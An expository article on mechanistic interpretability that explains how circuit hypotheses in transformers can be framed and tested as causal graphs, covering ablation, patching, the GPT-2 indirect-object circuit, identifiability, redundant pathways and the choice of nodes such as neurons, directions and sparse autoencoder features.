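# Testing whether a circuit hypothesis in a neural network identifies a unique causal graph

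## What a circuit hypothesis claims, and the causal terms needed to test it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a neural network do what, and in what order, to produce its outputs. One of its main products is the circuit, a small part of a network that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. A circuit hypothesis is the claim that the network produces that behaviour through a specified circuit whose parts have specified roles. Researchers usually draw it as boxes joined by arrows, where each arrow is a causal claim that changing one component's output will change the next component's output. The tools for testing such claims come from causal modelling, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces to the statistics of the 1920s and especially to the biologist Sewall Wright.

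### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability of being the next token. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

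Between the text and the scores lies a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12. The model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and each layer then changes these vectors by adding to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps of layer $\ell$ as

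$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors entering the layer, Attn for the layer's attention heads, and MLP for its multi-layer perceptron block. The formula omits a rescaling step. At any point, each vector equals its original embedding plus the output of every component so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Components "read" from the stream by taking it as input and "write" to it by adding their output.

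Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer. At each position, a head computes a query from that position's vector, and a key and a value from the vector at that position and each earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight that key's position gets, and the values determine what information the head moves. The head adds the weighted mix of values to the stream. When researchers say that a head "attends to" a word, they mean that the weight on that word's position is high. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size.

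The running sum makes circuits a natural idea because each component's contribution is a separate term, which an experimenter can delete or replace and then let the later layers recompute. It also makes circuits hard to delimit, since every component takes in the sum of everything written before it.

### The network as a causal graph

The computation graph shows which components feed into which. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses a version in which every attention head and every MLP block is a node, with further nodes for the inputs and the logits. An arrow runs from one node to another when the output of the first is an input to the second. A circuit is a subgraph that keeps only some of the arrows between input and output.

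Such a graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning its arrows have a direction and no path along them leads back to its start. For example, X → A → Y is a DAG, but adding an arrow from Y to X would create a cycle. A transformer's forward pass is also a DAG because a layer can feed later layers but not earlier ones, so layer 5 can feed layer 8 but not layer 3.

A structural causal model is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) together with a function for each node that computes its value from its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, gives a small example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, so A := X and B := X. The output is Y := A OR B, which is 1 when either copy is 1.

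A neural network is already a structural causal model, with activations (the values its components compute) as the variables and its layers as the functions. Unlike an epidemiologist, who has to infer the causal graph from data, an interpretability researcher can get the full graph from the code and, with the weights, set any node to any value. The open questions are which much smaller graph should count as the explanation of a behaviour and how much detail it should include. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives the extreme case, a formally correct but uninformative causal model with a single hidden node that computes everything the network computes.

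### Interventions, ablation and patching

An intervention, written do(A=a), sets node A to the value a and lets everything downstream recompute. In the small OR model, suppose the input is 1 and an experimenter applies do(A=0). B is still 1, so Y is still 1. The combination A=0, B=1 never occurs when the model runs undisturbed, because both nodes copy the same input. Intervening is useful because it separates variables that always move together, but the result describes a state that the model never enters by itself.

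Ablation removes a component's normal contribution by replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs, and resampling uses its value on a different input. The choice can change the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that was choosing between two answers to questions about capital cities. Zero ablation of these neurons cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while ablation of 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions hardly changed the margin, because those activations were nearly constant across questions. The model relied on that constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried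 information about the particular city.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Shi and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any replacement value, including zero. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked models a two-step question about *The Lion King* whose correct answer was "Scar", then copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a run that asked who the film's main character is. Qwen3-1.7B switched its answer to "Simba". Patching can therefore push the output towards a specific alternative that the experimenter named in advance, rather than only damage it.

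### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Before 2022, researchers mostly probed or patched parts of a model without tracing the whole route from input to output, according to Bau Lab's course page *Circuit Discovery*. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a whole route for one task, and its circuit became the field's standard example. The interpretability researcher Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the circuit "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

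The task is indirect object identification, as in the Mary-and-John sentence above. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, but that figure is not comparable to the 99.3%, which measures only which of the two names scores higher.

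A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads in seven groups carry it out. (The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* says 28.)

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it |
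| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from both |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
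| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend in the same way but lower the logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when ablation removes the name movers |

Wang and colleagues found the groups by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a refinement that patches a component's activation only along chosen routes. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then reran the normal sentence with one head set to its value from the altered sentence and every other head frozen, recorded the resulting input to a chosen later component, the receiver, and patched only that input into a final run. A large fall in the logit difference means the direct route from that head to the receiver matters. When the receiver was the logits, three late-layer heads stood out, and they called these the name movers. When the receiver was the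 name movers' queries, the four S-inhibition heads stood out. They repeated this step back towards the input.

Wang and colleagues needed other evidence for the roles they assigned to the heads. The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. When they passed the vector for a name directly through the part of each name mover that handles values, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues also suspected that the S-inhibition heads write two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position, so they built altered sentences that reversed one or both. Patching in the heads' outputs from those sentences lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77 with the identity signal reversed, to −0.99 with the position signal reversed, and to −3.16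 with both reversed. A negative value means that the model prefers the wrong name. This is the best of their experiments on the heads' roles, because the hypothesis predicted the direction of each change.

Other roles in the circuit have less evidence behind them. Wang and colleagues say they did not have time to fully check how the duplicate token and induction heads work. They also left the MLP blocks out of the circuit, although ablating all the MLP blocks after the first layer stops the model from doing the task.

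Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole with mean ablation. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. The circuit scored within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. They also tested a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few weaker heads. It has 13 heads by the paper's own list, half as many as the original circuit, and did slightly better on this measure, scoring within 0.1 of the full model.

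They preferred the larger circuit because of a further test, completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. When heads were removed at random or a whole group at a time, the larger circuit tracked the model well and the smaller one did not. But a search for the most damaging removals found sets of heads whose removal made the larger circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, and the smaller circuit did about equally badly.

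### Does the evidence single out one graph?

The 0.46 and the 0.1 measure circuit faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour. Causal discovery, the branch of statistics that infers graphs from data, uses "faithfulness" in an unrelated sense. Its causal faithfulness condition is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph. In the OR model, keeping A and setting B to zero leaves the output equal to X for every input, so the circuit through A is perfectly faithful in the interpretability sense. The model still violates the causal faithfulness condition. Anyone who knows B also knows A, so A gives no further information about Y. The data therefore show that A and Y are independent given B, although the graph has an arrow from A to Y.

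A hypothesis is identifiable when the allowed evidence fits it and no other hypothesis in a stated class. If two quantities X and Y rise and fall together, records alone fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", but setting X by hand and watching Y can show which is right. Whether a graph is identifiable therefore depends on which experiments are allowed. Hypotheses that fit the allowed evidence equally well form an equivalence class. Suppose the only test of a circuit in the OR model is to zero everything outside it and compare outputs. The circuit through A, the circuit through B, and the circuit with both all pass, so the equivalence class has three members, and a researcher who reports the first one found is reporting a result that depends on the order of the search.

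Some of this multiplicity is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that changing the coordinates inside a node, and adjusting whatever reads that node to match, yields a formally different causal model with the same output. The two models are not rival explanations, so definitions of identifiability usually allow for stated symmetries. A circuit through A and a circuit through B are rivals, because they predict different results for an intervention on A.

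Language models show similar disagreements. Across three small models, Yavuz found 28 question chains in which patching his 12 selected neurons made the model prefer the wrong answer. In 17 of these chains, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce this effect alone. His experiments did not map the connections between neurons, so they do not yet establish that there are competing causal graphs.

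A circuit hypothesis takes the form of a causal graph, and the usual evidence for it is that the graph's components matter and that together they suffice. The open question is whether that evidence rules out other graphs. An experiment on this question could fairly be called a "DAG-identifiability stress test", but no standard test suite exists under that or any other single name. Barez and colleagues say the field lacks standard evaluation even for simpler matters, and they propose five dimensions for it: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. However, two different circuits could score equally well on all five.

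## What it means for a circuit to be identifiable

One could object that there is nothing to identify in a neural network, because researchers already have its full causal graph and can run any intervention. They can also rerun a network, which is impossible for most events in the world. If a house burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike, nobody can repeat the night without the lightning. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares working on a language model to having a time machine, because a researcher can run the same input many times and test a different cause each time.

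Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) accept most of this in *Causal Abstraction*, a paper on when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one. They agree that nothing is hidden at the lowest level, since a model's weights and activation functions account for everything it does. But they argue that such a description gives people no understanding of how the model works. Interpretability researchers therefore propose a second, much simpler causal model and ask whether it is a faithful simplification of the first.

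The objection is right about the neuron-level graph, but a circuit hypothesis is about a reduced graph. The hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, for example, keeps 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Many reduced graphs can come from one full graph, and even perfect knowledge of the full graph isn't enough to decide which one to call the explanation. Full control of the network does help, because whenever two reduced graphs imply different results for an intervention, researchers can run it and check the result. The remaining ambiguity is between graphs that imply the same results for every experiment the researchers count as relevant.

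### Four parts that may not be unique

Two explanations of a network can differ without conflicting, for example when one describes single neurons and the other describes whole layers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore call two explanations incompatible only if both address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

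Méloux and colleagues ask four questions about uniqueness. When researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it, the questions are whether the circuit is unique and whether its interpretation is. Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network, which raises the same questions about the algorithm and its location. For a hypothesis drawn as a graph, it helps to ask instead about the uniqueness of its nodes, edges, roles and algorithm.

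The nodes are ambiguous when different sets of components reproduce the behaviour, like A and B in the OR model. The edges can be ambiguous even when the nodes are known. Two circuits may contain the same three heads but differ in whether the earliest head feeds the last one directly or only through the middle one. Ablating the earliest head can have the same effect in both circuits. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to change the earliest head while holding the middle one fixed.

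A neuron's role can be ambiguous even when every node and arrow in the circuit is settled. Suppose a neuron receives two binary inputs, and its activation is 0.1 when both are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if the threshold for counting it as "on" is 0.3, and an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7. Méloux and colleagues searched for such labels in a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and found hundreds of consistent labellings for the average circuit.

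The algorithm is the overall procedure for computing the output. XOR of P and Q can be computed as "P or Q, but not both" or as "P without Q, or Q without P". These procedures always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values, so a network could in principle implement one and not the other. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their XOR network, and both passed perfectly.

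### A task as three choices

To say that only one explanation fits, one has to say what it must fit, and how well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with three choices, which together make up an "interpretability task":

- a distribution $\mu$ over causal queries, where a query is any well-defined question about the network, such as what it outputs when an experimenter sets one head to zero;
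- a class $\mathcal{E}$ of permitted explanations, such as all subgraphs of the computation graph;
- a discrepancy measure $D$, which scores how far an explanation's answer is from the true one.

The risk of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the queries:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big].$$

Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network and the inputs that define the behaviour, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer one gets from $e$. The task is identifiable if exactly one $e$ in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest risk, leaving aside symmetries the researchers agreed in advance to ignore.

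Researchers make these choices whenever they pick a method, usually without writing them down. In a standard circuit faithfulness test, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of subgraphs, $D$ compares output distributions, and $\mu$ contains a single kind of experiment, ablating everything outside the candidate circuit. Interchange interventions allow a broader $\mu$. The experimenter replaces a value in both the network and the hypothesised algorithm with the corresponding value from another input, then checks whether the outputs still agree. If $\mu$ weights all interchanges equally and $D$ counts each disagreement as 1, the share of trials in which the outputs agree is exactly one minus the risk.

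The formula also helps separate four problems that researchers often group together as "fragility". Estimation error means the measured risk is inaccurate because the sample of queries or inputs was small or because results vary with the random seed. Misspecification means even the best explanation in the class has a high risk, so the class itself is wrong. Non-identifiability means incompatible explanations tie for the lowest risk. The fourth problem is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, as when someone shows that a simple classifier can read a concept from a network's activations and reports that the network computes the concept. Comparison with randomised networks catches many of these mismatches.

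More data reduces estimation error but does not resolve non-identifiability. With unlimited data, a researcher would know the risk of each tied explanation exactly, and the risks would still be equal. A single experiment can also settle one question and leave another open. The effect of patching a given head on given inputs is a single number, because the network and the intervention are both fully specified. But this effect does not establish that the mechanism is located in that head, since another head may be able to perform the same function.

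### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces non-identifiability to two sources. Underspecification occurs when the evidence is too limited to choose between models, as when many different models fit the same inputs and outputs. It mainly affects methods that predict rather than intervene, such as the classifiers just mentioned. Overdetermination occurs when the network itself contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, and it mainly affects ablation, circuit discovery and interchange interventions. With underspecification, a rival model may describe something that doesn't exist in the network, whereas with overdetermination each rival can describe a real pathway, and the error lies in calling it the only one.

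The paper prescribes a smaller $\mathcal{E}$ (simpler or more constrained explanations) for underspecification and a richer $\mu$ (more targeted interventions) for overdetermination. This is a good rule of thumb, but both problems appear in the formula as a tie, and the remedy for one sometimes resolves the other. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, gives the example of a layer whose activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. The layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier concept may cause both the activations and the refusal. This is underspecification, but the natural way to resolve it is to intervene on the layer, which enriches $\mu$.

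Overdetermination defeats the most obvious experiment, which is to remove one cause at a time. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so removing either rock alone would make it look as if neither mattered. Similarly, if two neurons can each drive a third close to its maximum, ablating either one alone barely changes anything downstream.

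Mueller distinguishes simultaneous causes from preemption, in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. His example of preemption is the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. A researcher can find them by ablating the name movers and searching again, but when causes are simultaneous, no single ablation reveals a cause from which to start the search.

It isn't clear how often strict overdetermination occurs in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown it in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to an example. It reports OR gates in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, mostly between components in nearby layers, alongside AND gates and "adders", where contributions sum.

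Additive contributions can also produce rival circuits, without an OR gate, when researchers turn a continuous effect into a yes-or-no verdict. If 12 neurons together shift a model's margin by more than twice the amount needed to flip its answer, two separate halves of the group may each be enough to flip it. Yavuz's results seem to fit this pattern. A roughly additive formula explained between 84% and 90% of the variation in the effects of his neuron subsets, depending on the model. Yet non-overlapping subsets could each flip the answer in 13 of the 15 question chains where the model's original margin was small, and in 4 of the 13 where it was large. Yavuz treats the split between small and large margins as exploratory because he chose the cut-off after looking at one model's results.

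### The two-pathway example in full

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the OR model as the smallest case of overdetermination. The input X is 1 with probability $p$, where $0 < p < 1$, and A and B both copy X. The four possible circuits over the internal nodes are the empty circuit ∅, {A}, {B} and {A, B}.

To run a circuit, the experimenter sets every node outside it to zero. Interventions on nodes inside the circuit work as usual, but interventions on nodes outside it do nothing because those nodes stay at zero. The discrepancy is the total variation distance between output distributions, which in this deterministic model is 0 when the outputs match and 1 when they don't. Its average over X is the probability that the circuit gives the wrong output.

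Start with the usual faithfulness test, in which the only query is what the network outputs for each X when nobody intervenes. Call this distribution $\mu_0$. Either copy alone is enough to reproduce X, so {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X = 1. Therefore

$$L_{\mu_0}(e) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } e \text{ is the empty circuit,} \\ 0 & \text{for the other three.} \end{cases}$$

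Three circuits tie, so the task is not identifiable.

The common preference for the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied, with one node each. Swapping the names A and B gives back exactly the same model, so no property of the model distinguishes the two circuits. Any preference that treats the two nodes alike, such as one for simplicity or sparsity, must give both circuits the same score.

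The paper slightly overstates its result when it adds that no preference of this symmetric kind can select a unique explanation. A preference for the *largest* circuit treats A and B alike and selects {A, B}. The paper's proof shows only that no such preference can choose between {A} and {B}. A rule that favours the largest circuit would be useless in practice, since it would always return the whole network.

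Now add interventions on each node, and call the new distribution $\mu_1$. The table gives the probability that each circuit's output is wrong.

| Query | Network's output | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | $p$ |
| do(A=0) | X | $p$ | 0 | 0 | $p$ |
| do(A=1) | 1 | 0 | $1-p$ | 0 | 1 |
| do(B=0) | X | 0 | $p$ | 0 | $p$ |
| do(B=1) | 1 | $1-p$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

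In the network, do(B=1) forces Y to 1 whatever the input is. In circuit {A} it has no effect, so Y still equals X, and the circuit is wrong when X = 0. Circuit {B} fails in the same way under do(A=1). Only {A, B} is right in every row, so it is the unique minimiser and the task has become identifiable. If $p$ is one half and the five queries have equal weight, the risks are 0.2 for {A}, 0.2 for {B}, 0 for {A, B} and 0.7 for the empty circuit.

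In the do(A=0) row, zeroing A leaves the network's output unchanged, so a researcher who keeps only the components whose ablation changes the output would discard both A and B. But the same null result counts against circuit {A}, in which zeroing A should have fixed the output at 0. This evidence comes from comparing the network and the circuit under the same intervention, as the completeness test of Wang and colleagues also does. Mueller instead recommends switching components on when they are inactive as well as off when they are active. In the OR model this finds both nodes, because on input 0, forcing either one to 1 flips the output.

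This result has two limitations. Preferring small circuits ruled out {A, B}, the candidate that the richer evidence identified. And {A, B} is the entire network, so the unique answer in this example doesn't simplify it. If the network also had a node C that copied X and fed into nothing, {A, B} and {A, B, C} would both fit every query, and preferring the smaller one would do no harm. It is sensible to use simplicity to choose among circuits that have survived the interventions, but risky to do so before running them.

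### Why more queries can only remove exact fits

The example follows a general rule. Let $Z(\mu)$ be the set of explanations that are exactly right on every query to which $\mu$ gives weight. If $\mu'$ covers all the queries in $\mu$ and some more, then

$$Z(\mu') \subseteq Z(\mu).$$

Each query is a condition that an explanation has to meet, so adding queries can't make a failed explanation fit. The sizes of the weights don't matter as long as they are positive. Removing queries therefore can't make an explanation unique, because it can only add exact fits.

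The rule concerns exact fits, so it applies to the *best* explanation only if some explanation in the class fits exactly. In a variant of the OR example that is not in the paper, only {A} and {B} are permitted, $p$ is one half, and the queries are "no intervention" and do(A=0). Circuit {B} is right on both queries and {A} is wrong half the time on do(A=0), so {B} is the unique best explanation. If we add do(A=1) and weight all three queries equally, {B} is wrong half the time on the new query, and both circuits have a risk of one sixth. The set of exact fits has shrunk from one to none, consistent with the rule, but the set of best explanations has grown from one to two. Moving a little weight from do(A=1) to do(A=0) makes {B} the unique best explanation again, although the network has not changed.

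Published circuits are mostly in this second situation. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small misses the full model's score by 0.46, and the only subgraph guaranteed to fit every query exactly is the full computation graph. Researchers therefore accept circuits within some tolerance, but the rule no longer holds if that tolerance applies to the average error. Adding enough queries that a bad circuit gets right will lower its average error until it passes. If the tolerance applies to each query separately, a circuit that fails one query stays rejected no matter how many others are added.

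### What identifiability depends on

It makes little sense, then, to ask whether a network has a unique circuit without saying more. The answer depends on the network, the behaviour, the permitted explanations and the permitted interventions together, and on how one measures error. In the OR model it is easy to change one of these at a time:

- With no interventions, three circuits tie. With interventions on A and B, one circuit wins.
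- If the gate is AND instead of OR, then zeroing B stops circuit {A} from ever producing a 1. The plain faithfulness test now has {A, B} as its only exact fit, with no further interventions.
- If the added interventions are only do(A=1) and do(B=1), they expose the smaller circuits through inputs where X = 0. On a test set where X is always 1, the three-way tie returns.
- If the researcher permits only {A} as an explanation, {A} is trivially unique.

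The last of these is the easiest to abuse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework can't stop researchers from choosing a task on which their favoured explanation does best. It asks only that they report the choice, so readers can see that a short list of candidates was assumed rather than found.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the dependence on interventions with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Yavuz's capital-city experiment shows the same dependence in a real model. The same 12 neurons looked important under zero ablation but irrelevant when he swapped in their values from other questions. Whether two circuits even count as rivals depends on the test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes structurally different but functionally interchangeable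 circuits in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its rival circuits were not interchangeable.

When several circuits tie, a researcher can still report what they all have in common. In the OR model, every circuit that passes the plain faithfulness test contains at least one of A and B, so the evidence establishes that much but not that A is in the circuit. Joshi and colleagues list the step from finding *a* circuit to claiming to have found *the* circuit among the common gaps between evidence and claim in interpretability papers.

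In the OR model, it is easy to see which interventions will separate the pathways. In a large network, the redundant pathways may change with the context, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would separate them. Testing every combination is infeasible. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form a manageable 10,296 pairs, but they form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets.

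## Choosing the nodes of the causal graph

A researcher has to choose the variables of a causal model before drawing any arrows. In epidemiology there are usually obvious candidates, such as smoking and lung cancer. But a transformer's activations are long lists of numbers, which one can group or recombine in many ways, and each way gives a graph with different nodes. Using GPT-2 small's attention heads as the nodes is one such choice, and it alone allows $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible circuits, one for each subset of heads.

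### Neurons, heads and MLP blocks

Neurons are the oldest candidates for nodes. Barez and colleagues report that researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected neurons in recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Using neurons as nodes means assuming that each has one role, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

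Superposition causes two problems for a graph whose nodes are neurons. If one neuron responds to both legal citations and percent signs, ablating it tests two hypotheses at once, and any arrow leaving it combines two causal claims. If a concept is spread over fifty neurons, no single node represents it, and ablating any one of the fifty may have almost no effect.

Attention heads and MLP blocks are much larger units. Using them as nodes assumes that each has a single role in the behaviour under study. Ameisen and colleagues object that such large components play many unrelated roles across different texts. The problem can appear even within one task. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit, for example, seem to write both an identity signal and a position signal. A graph with one node per head has a single arrow from such a head to a name mover, so it can support the claim that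 the head affects the name mover, but it can't show which of the two signals matters.

### Rotating the basis

A concept may also correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many coordinates. But in some parts of a network, the coordinate axes are arbitrary. A constructed two-dimensional example shows why.

Suppose one layer multiplies the input $x = (x_1, x_2)$ by a matrix $W$ to produce two middle values $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and a later layer multiplies these by $V$ to produce the output $y$. Let

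$$W = V = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $y = 25x$, and the graph has two separate chains, $x_1 \to h_1 \to y_1$ and $x_2 \to h_2 \to y_2$. Now rotate the middle values by about 53 degrees with the matrix $R$, and undo the rotation in the next weights:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad RW = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -4 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad VR^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

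The new network computes $VR^{-1}RW = VW$, so it gives the same output as the old one for every input. But each new middle value depends on both inputs and affects both outputs. For the input $(2, 1)$ the two networks compare as follows.

| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Middle values | (10, 5) | (2, 11) |
| Output | (50, 25) | (50, 25) |
| Arrows in the graph | 4 | 8 |
| Output after zeroing the first middle value | (0, 25) | (44, 33) |

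Ablation in the original network suggests two independent mechanisms, while ablation in the rotated network suggests two nodes that both contribute to everything. Both measurements are correct. Zeroing the first rotated value is the same as moving the original pair from (10, 5) to (8.8, 6.6), which is a legitimate experiment on the original network, but nobody would call it ablating a node.

Running more interventions does not help choose between the two bases, because every intervention in one has an exact counterpart in the other. It is reasonable to prefer the original basis because its graph needs fewer arrows, but the experiments do not establish that the sparser graph is the correct one.

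A transformer's residual stream permits this kind of rotation. Every component reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream and adjust all of those matrices to match without changing the model's outputs. The rescaling step before each component doesn't prevent this, because it divides by the vector's length, which rotation preserves, and one can merge its other operations, which are linear, into the neighbouring weights beforehand. One can make a similar change inside an attention head, to the matrix that computes the values and the matrix that writes them to the stream, because no non-linear function acts between them.

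The rotation no longer preserves the network's outputs when the layers are separated by an elementwise non-linearity, which applies the same function to each number separately. We can see this by adding a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between the two layers of the example and using the input $(1, 2)$. The original middle values, $(5, 10)$, pass through the ReLU unchanged and give the output $(25, 50)$. The rotated middle values, $(-5, 10)$, become $(0, 10)$ and give the output $(40, 30)$.

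The architecture therefore fixes a basis for an MLP's neurons, apart from some harmless symmetries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that one can always reorder the neurons, and that in a ReLU network one can also scale a neuron's input up and its output down by the same factor. Neither change mixes neurons. But this basis can still be hard to interpret, since the polysemantic neurons are in this part of the network.

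### Directions and subspaces

Researchers have to find meaningful directions in the residual stream from data. They may train a classifier to read a concept from the activations, or search for a subspace that behaves like a variable in a hypothesised algorithm. Using such a direction as a node assumes that the network itself uses it. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that this assumption can fail even when patching the direction changes the output as expected.

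This can happen when patching activates a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(a, b)$. The value of $a$ is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones. Later layers read only $b$, which is always 0 in normal use. Patching along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ from a plural sentence into a singular one changes the activation from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$, and the output changes because $b$ has changed. The diagonal direction predicts grammatical number, and patching it changes the output, even though the network doesn't use number here. Patching $a$ alone or $b$ alone between the same two sentences doesn't change the output.

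### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once, without labels. It turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature values $z$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a non-linear function that makes most entries of $z$ zero. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$ while keeping few features active at a time. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the number of features is the dictionary size. Since there are usually many more features than coordinates in $h$, researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single concept and make a better node than a neuron.

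To be *the* nodes of the network, these features would have to form a set that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones). Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a set canonical in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing autoencoders of different sizes, mostly on GPT-2 small.

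Leask and colleagues test completeness by stitching, which inserts features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the feature carried information that the smaller one lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller one already had that information, which is now counted twice. They sorted features by their highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller autoencoder, where 1 means two directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. They set the threshold at 0.7 because features below it tended to improve reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no match above this threshold in an autoencoder with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterparts in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3, so a circuit built from the smaller autoencoder's features could not have had a node for it.

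To test atomicity, they trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-autoencoder, on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It represented each direction as a combination of about four of its 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein split into features that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. These decompositions explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. This is good evidence that many features share parts, but much of the variance is unexplained, and the parts may not be atomic either, since they come from another sparse autoencoder.

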